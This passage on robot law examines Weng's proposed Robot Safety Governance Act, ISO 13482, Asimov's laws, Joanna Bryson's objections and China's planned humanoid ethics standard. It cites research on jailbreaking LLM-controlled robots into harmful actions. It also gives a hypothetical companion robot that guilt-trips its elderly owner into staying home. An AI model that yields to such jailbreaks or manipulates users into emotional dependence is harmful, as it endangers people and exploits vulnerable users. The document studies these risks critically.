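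The European Union has another way to give standards legal force. ISO prepared the new edition of 13482 under a request from the European Commission, and the draft has annexes that relate it to the EU's machinery laws. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that it is equally safe. This approach gives a standard much of the force that Weng wants and lets engineers revise it without going back to parliament. It seems a better model for Japan than writing the standard into a statute, because the revision of ISO 13482 has already taken years and a legislature would add more.

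The most contested part of Weng's proposal is that ethical limits should be written into the robot's code and have the force of law. This approach suits some limits. ISO 13482 already has "software limits", which restrict a robot's speed, force or working area through its control system, and a law could make certain values for these limits compulsory.

Ethical limits are much harder to write down. Suppose a robot is helping to wash a nursing home resident with dementia, and she pushes it away. Requiring the robot to always stop would follow her wishes but may leave her cold, wet and at risk of slipping, while requiring it to finish could amount to force. A human carer would look at her face, talk to her and perhaps try again in ten minutes. A court could judge afterwards whether the carer acted reasonably, but a legislator who puts the limit into code has to decide before anyone knows the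 facts.

### Weng's case against Asimov's laws

The proposal goes back to a 2009 paper by Weng, Chen and Sun, who used the term "safety intelligence" for built-in limits on a robot's autonomy that keep its behaviour safe when the robot faces open-texture risk. They also had to say what form the limits should take, and the best-known candidate came from fiction.

Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in a short story in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Many of Asimov's stories are about how these laws go wrong.

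Weng and his co-authors doubted that the laws could ever be a suitable basis for robot safety, partly because robots cannot interpret rules in natural language. "Harm" might mean a bruise, an insult or a lost job, and a robot would need something like human intelligence to work out which of these the first law covers. They proposed a "legal machine language" instead, in which people translate the rules into code beforehand and the robot carries them out without interpreting them.

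Legal machine language moves the interpretation to the programmer, who faces Hart's problem of settling every case in advance. It makes a robot more predictable, but it can't make the rules more complete.

### Can robots follow written rules now?

The premise about language is less plausible now. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Pierre Sermanet, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave AI models that can control robots a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. They tested the models on a benchmark called ASIMOV, which includes dangerous situations generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best constitution, the models' judgements agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with no constitution or with the constitutions that people had written.

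The researchers produced their best rules by having an AI model look for situations in which a rule led to a bad answer, then rewrite the rule to allow for them. Courts do something similar when a new case shows that an old rule was too broad. The researchers' method is close to the opposite of legal machine language, since the rule stays in words and the robot's model interprets it.

By 2026 developers were using language models to run robots, from understanding spoken requests to planning movements. Such a robot has a good chance of understanding that the grandmother who shouts "Drop it!" wants it to stop. Weng and his co-authors were right about the robots of 2009, but their main technical reason for preferring code is weaker now that robots can interpret natural-language rules.

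It doesn't entirely remove the case for code. A score of 84.3% means the model disagrees with people in about one case in six. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but a benchmark can only sample the situations a robot will meet. People can also use specially worded prompts to make a model break its rules. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Alexander Robey and colleagues (2024) used such prompts to get three robotic systems, including a commercial robot dog, to accept commands for harmful actions, often with a success rate of 100%. A force limit in a separate controller would still hold after such an attack, because the controller doesn't take instructions in English.

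A sensible design would therefore use code to cap speed and force, and written rules to guide decisions that depend on context, such as what to do when a resident pushes the robot away. Weng's Act could reasonably make the caps compulsory, since an inspector can measure speed and force with a stopwatch and a force sensor. The case for making the written rules compulsory is weaker, because an inspector can read them and still not know how the robot will apply them.

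## What is robot law, and how does it differ from robot ethics?

The Robot Safety Governance Act is one part of a larger field that Weng calls "robot law", which deals with robots that share homes, streets and workplaces with people. Robot law overlaps a great deal with robot ethics, since both cover matters such as privacy, deception and emotional attachment. The main difference is that laws can be enforced. A company can ignore an ethical guideline and keep selling its robot, but a court or a ministry can stop it if it ignores a law. Weng's case for a separate field depends on this difference, although several of his own proposals blur it.

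### How Weng's definition changed

In their 2009 paper, Weng, Chen and Sun divided the field into four branches: ethics, rights, policy and safety. If a nursing home uses a robot to lift a woman out of bed, whether it might drop her is a safety issue, and whether public insurance should pay for it is a policy issue. Whether the home may leave her with a machine for most of the day is an ethical issue. Rights would come up only if someone argued that the robot itself had a legal claim to decent treatment.

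The three authors also supported a ban on giving robots humanlike minds. This would prevent most disputes about robot rights, because a machine without a mind has no interests for the law to protect. But the ban would be hard to enforce. A robot that runs on a language model can already talk about its hopes and fears, and inspectors would have no agreed test for whether it has a mind.

Weng's 2010 article *Beyond Robot Ethics* proposed a "legislative consortium", a group that would work on legislation for social robots, which talk and interact with people. The title suggests that he thought ethical discussion was not enough.

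The plan was more specific by 2015. In the case study of the Fukuoka tests, robot law consists of two new statutes and revisions to existing laws. The Robot Safety Governance Act would cover safety, and the Humanoid Morality Act would define proper relations between people and humanlike robots. The revisions would deal with obstacles such as the Road Traffic Act. This plan is more useful to a legislature than the four branches because a parliament could pass each part. Weng also now wanted a statute on ethics, which in 2009 he had treated as a subject to study.

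*Robot Law 1.0* (Weng, 2018) divides the field into three paradigms, Robot Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, which match the law to stages in the development of AI. This makes some sense, because a legislature regulating simple delivery carts doesn't have to decide how to regulate far more capable machines. But robots' abilities haven't developed evenly. By 2026 robots could hold a conversation, while some four-legged models still had trouble with stairs. Lawmakers may therefore need rules on emotional attachment to robots before engineers can reliably keep robots from falling.

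Under Robot Law 1.0, Weng recommends "social system design", which means planning law, certification, professional ethics and robot design together. *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots* divides the approach into special zones, certification, professional ethics and the design of "robot sociability", roughly how a robot behaves around others.

Suppose a company makes a companion robot for elderly people who live alone. Whenever its owner puts on a coat, the robot says, "Please don't go, I'll be lonely." A certification laboratory checks the battery, the sharp edges and the risk of tripping, and finds nothing wrong. The company then tests the robot in a special zone, where a local day centre notices that three of its regulars have stopped coming to lunch. The engineers have a professional duty to report this, even though customers love the line. The designers change the line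 to "Have a nice time."

The laboratory wasn't looking for this problem, and without the duty to report, the company might have kept quiet about a feature that helped sell its robots. That is a good argument for planning the parts together. But somebody has to pass the information along, and that didn't happen when, two decades after the Fukuoka tests, a Tokyo transport office found no precedent for a walking robot.

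### Ethics standards and enforceable law

In April 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. In *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, Weng (2016) describes it as the world's first ethical standard for social robots. The guide applies the method of a safety standard to ethics, with designers looking for "ethical hazards" and reducing the risks to an acceptable level. Weng mentions two of these hazards, deception and anthropomorphism, which is people's habit of treating a thing as if it had human feelings or intentions. BS 8611 only gives guidelines, so a company can ignore it.

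In the introduction to an interview, Weng asked whether BS 8611 might conflict with ISO 13482. He didn't return to the question, but it's a good one, because the two standards could easily lead a designer to different choices. A robot that helps people in the bathroom needs sensors to detect someone stepping into its path. A camera does this well, but it also films people undressed. Similarly, if a robot has large eyes that look where it is about to turn, they help people keep out of its way but also make it seem alive.

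A designer can often satisfy both standards. The bathroom robot could use a depth sensor that records shapes instead of pictures, and the other robot could project an arrow onto the floor. When no design satisfies both, the safety standard will probably win, because customers and courts worry more about a broken hip than about a false impression. This supports Weng's view that ethical guidance needs some legal force if companies are to follow it against their own interests.

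Weng proposed the Humanoid Morality Act, which would regulate robot ethics, but he was less sure about such regulation a year later, in the 2016 interview. He said that the special zones had shown strong demand for regulation of road traffic, privacy, telecommunications, safety and tax, but that it was not clear whether robot ethics should be regulated.

An ethical rule can become a law, as the rule against theft did. Robot law and robot ethics therefore differ mainly in who can enforce a rule, and much less in subject. Legislators need a way to choose which ethical rules to enforce. One reasonable test is whether breaking the rule harms someone who had no say in the matter, and whether an outsider could tell that a company had broken it. A rule against secretly filming visitors passes easily. A rule that robots must respect human dignity may be right, but a manufacturer might not know what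 to change to comply with it.

By 2024 Weng was looking for an approach between legislation and ethical guidelines. With Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo, he edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human-Robot Interaction*, which has 46 chapters on subjects from consumer law to robots in religious settings. In Kyushu University's *Are we ready for the ethical challenges of AI and robots?* (2024), he says his own chapter, on ethical design and standardization, addresses the "pacing problem", the gap between fast progress in AI and slow legislation. He describes a range of tools from "hard" legislation to "soft" ethical guidelines, and wants solutions that "balance enforceability and flexibility".

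One of his solutions is a set of global ethics standards from the IEEE. His working group there was compiling a database of ethical cases from different countries, separating shared issues from regional ones. This could help a company that sells the same robot in Osaka and Milan. But the standards are voluntary, like ISO 13482, so they are flexible but hard to enforce.

The handbook also shows how far the field has moved since 2009, when Weng and his co-authors wrote mostly about physical safety. Weng and Pagallo (2024), in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, concentrate on expressive, humanoid robots that people anthropomorphize. The danger with such robots may come from how people feel about them. Weng's Humanoid Morality Act was an earlier attempt to deal with those feelings in law.

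### The man who kicked Pepper

In 2015 a drunk 60-year-old man in Japan kicked a Pepper, a small humanoid robot, which moved more slowly afterward. Police arrested him, but according to Business Insider's *This researcher has an interesting theory for why robots need legal rights*, he could be held liable for property damage at most.

Weng thought this showed a gap in the law. He told the outlet that current laws "do not help human beings to project their empathy" when they deal with humanoid robots. He wanted to give robots a special status, the "Third Existence". Shuji Hashimoto, a robotics professor at Waseda University, coined the term for a category between living beings and inanimate things. A robot in this category may look and act alive without being aware of anything.

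Weng called robots "objects of law" and expected them to remain so for some time, whether or not they had feelings. His words don't support the headline's reference to "legal rights". A subject of law can hold rights and owe duties, as a person or a company does, while an object of law is something the rules are about. For example, animal cruelty laws protect a dog, though it can't sue anyone.

A kick in a shop is a poor test of the Third Existence because ordinary property law already covers it. The category would make a difference if the man owned the robot. People may legally smash their own televisions but not beat their own dogs. If robots had a status like that of pets, a man who beat his own Pepper in front of his children might be breaking the law, even if he paid for every repair.

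Weng would justify such a rule by its effect on people. Immanuel Kant similarly argued that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with human beings. The great advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on robots having feelings, but it does require evidence that people who mistreat robots go on to treat people worse. The kick isn't such evidence, since it shows only that a drunk man lost his temper. A law would also need exceptions, because engineers regularly shove walking robots to test their balance.

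Gurvinder Virk, who chaired the committee behind ISO 13482 and wrote an article on the standard with Weng, was more cautious about the timing. He told Business Insider that it may be fine to treat robots like any other product for now, but more autonomous ones may need specific rules later.

### Joanna Bryson's objections

The most useful criticism comes from Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who was at the University of Bath when Weng interviewed her in December 2016. As a doctoral student she had worked on a robot that did not function and was just motors welded together in the shape of a human, yet people thought they had moral obligations to it. Weng is evidently right that people feel something for humanoid robots, but Bryson thinks they are confused, and a law that encouraged their empathy would reinforce the confusion.

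Her main objection is that giving a machine moral status is a "moral hazard", meaning that it is likely to make people do the wrong thing. It lets those who build and operate the machine escape responsibility. Her clearest example is military weapons. Soldiers, commanders and governments already have trouble dividing the blame for a wrongful killing, and if the weapon could be blamed, they could all avoid responsibility. She objects to Asimov's laws partly because they too make the robot responsible.

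Bryson also gives two reasons why robots should not be legal persons. First, human justice relies on punishment, which works because people suffer shame, pain and regret. A well-designed robot doesn't need these, and a designer who added them could remove them. Second, robots can't be counted the way people can. If one program controls a thousand delivery robots and one runs over someone's foot, it's unclear whether the defendant would be that robot, the program or the whole fleet.

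These two reasons count against personhood but not against Weng's position, because he treats robots as objects of law, which cannot be put on trial. Weng and Bryson nearly agree about humanlike minds. She argues that people are obliged to build AI to which they have no obligations, and the ban Weng supported in 2009 would have much the same effect.

Bryson's point about responsibility does apply to Weng's proposal. According to Business Insider, he proposed that the owner, not the manufacturer, be liable when a robot does wrong. Bryson, following a set of British principles for robotics, holds the manufacturer responsible if a product fails to meet its advertised specification, and the owner or operator responsible if they use it improperly.

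A household robot might download a software update overnight and, the next morning, swing its arm too wide and break a visitor's wrist. If only the owner is liable, the family pays for a change it didn't make and couldn't have inspected. Weng's full position is milder than the press version. In the Fukuoka case study, he leaves the manufacturer liable for defects and compares the robot to a pet only when it makes its own decision. But this gives the manufacturer a strong reason to describe every fault as a decision. Bryson warns about the same moral hazard, which can arise even if the robot isn't a legal person.

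Weng's language sometimes makes this worse. In the abstract of his 2018 chapter, he hopes social system design will make robots more likely to "abide by moral obligations". Bryson would say the obligations belong to the designers, who should build a machine that behaves acceptably. An engineer might write the same code either way, but the difference matters when something goes wrong and a court has to decide who failed.

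She also worries about robots as "friends" and "lovers". She asks how children who mostly relate to things they own will learn to be equal partners with a spouse or a colleague. This counts somewhat against the Third Existence, because a law that treats robots a little like pets could strengthen people's attachment to them. But she mainly objects to the product, and such robots would be on sale whatever their legal status. She offers no more evidence for this effect on children than Weng does for the effect of kicking robots.

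Bryson was not replying to the Humanoid Morality Act, and she told Weng she had not had time to read his case study. She and Weng agree more about regulation in general than these objections suggest. She calls a robot well designed if its maker will take full responsibility for its actions and governments are willing to license it as safe. She says the licence matters because some companies are richer than many countries and may accept risks that ordinary citizens would not. In Weng's terms, she wants both post-safety and pre-safety regulation.

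### China's plan to regulate emotional bonds

Japan has not passed anything like the Humanoid Morality Act, but China may soon have rules on the same subject. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a project to write a national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The report doesn't mention Weng, and any resemblance to his proposal may be a coincidence.

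The standard isn't binding yet, as the ministry was only asking for comments, from 3 to 9 December, on its plan to write one. But it intends the finished standard to be mandatory. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails to comply with a mandatory standard.

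Under the plan, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. It would need a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode, and the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Manufacturers could not let it encourage emotional dependence, and they would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship. The plan also sets rules on personal data, including automatic protection in private settings and permanent erasure when the owner scraps the robot.

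After the Pepper incident, Weng wanted the law to help people feel empathy for humanoids, whereas the Chinese ministry worries that people may come to feel too much. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports the ministry's warning that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity. A government could address both concerns by punishing people who attack robots and stopping companies from making robots that beg their owners to stay. But the Chinese plan places duties on companies and officials and gives the robot no special status.

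It also meets Bryson's demand that responsibility stay with people. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethical incident to whoever was responsible. Stan lists developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers among those who would have duties. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. They know what is technically possible, but they would benefit from a narrow definition of "excessive".

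China is also using soft rules. On 30 November, two days before the announcement, the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they tell developers to mark robots clearly as robots, let people interrupt them, and prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation when users are children, elderly or disabled. Much of this overlaps with the planned standard, so a rule could move from guidance to law within a few years with little change in wording. The industry ministry had prepared for this in August by proposing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) says the draft also called for standards on ethics and social impact.

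Weng's recent position is softer than the industry ministry's. According to Kyushu University's account of the handbook, older people may come to see a robotic carer as a true companion, and ethical guidelines are needed. China would use law to address the same problem, as Weng proposed in 2015.

Some of the planned rules would be easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a robot has an identifier and an off switch. Rules on emotional dependence would be harder to enforce. A robot that says "I missed you" when its owner comes home is being pleasant, but it may be manipulating her if it says so every time she reaches for the door. The standard would have to tell manufacturers when such talk becomes manipulation, perhaps by limiting what a robot may say when somebody tries to leave or turn it off.

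The off switch may also be least useful to the people who need it most. One resident in Wright's study would not eat or go to bed without Paro, the robotic seal, and was very unlikely to turn off its emotional mode herself. Somebody else would have to decide for her, and the care home might have to choose between leaving her too attached to the machine and risking that she would refuse to eat.
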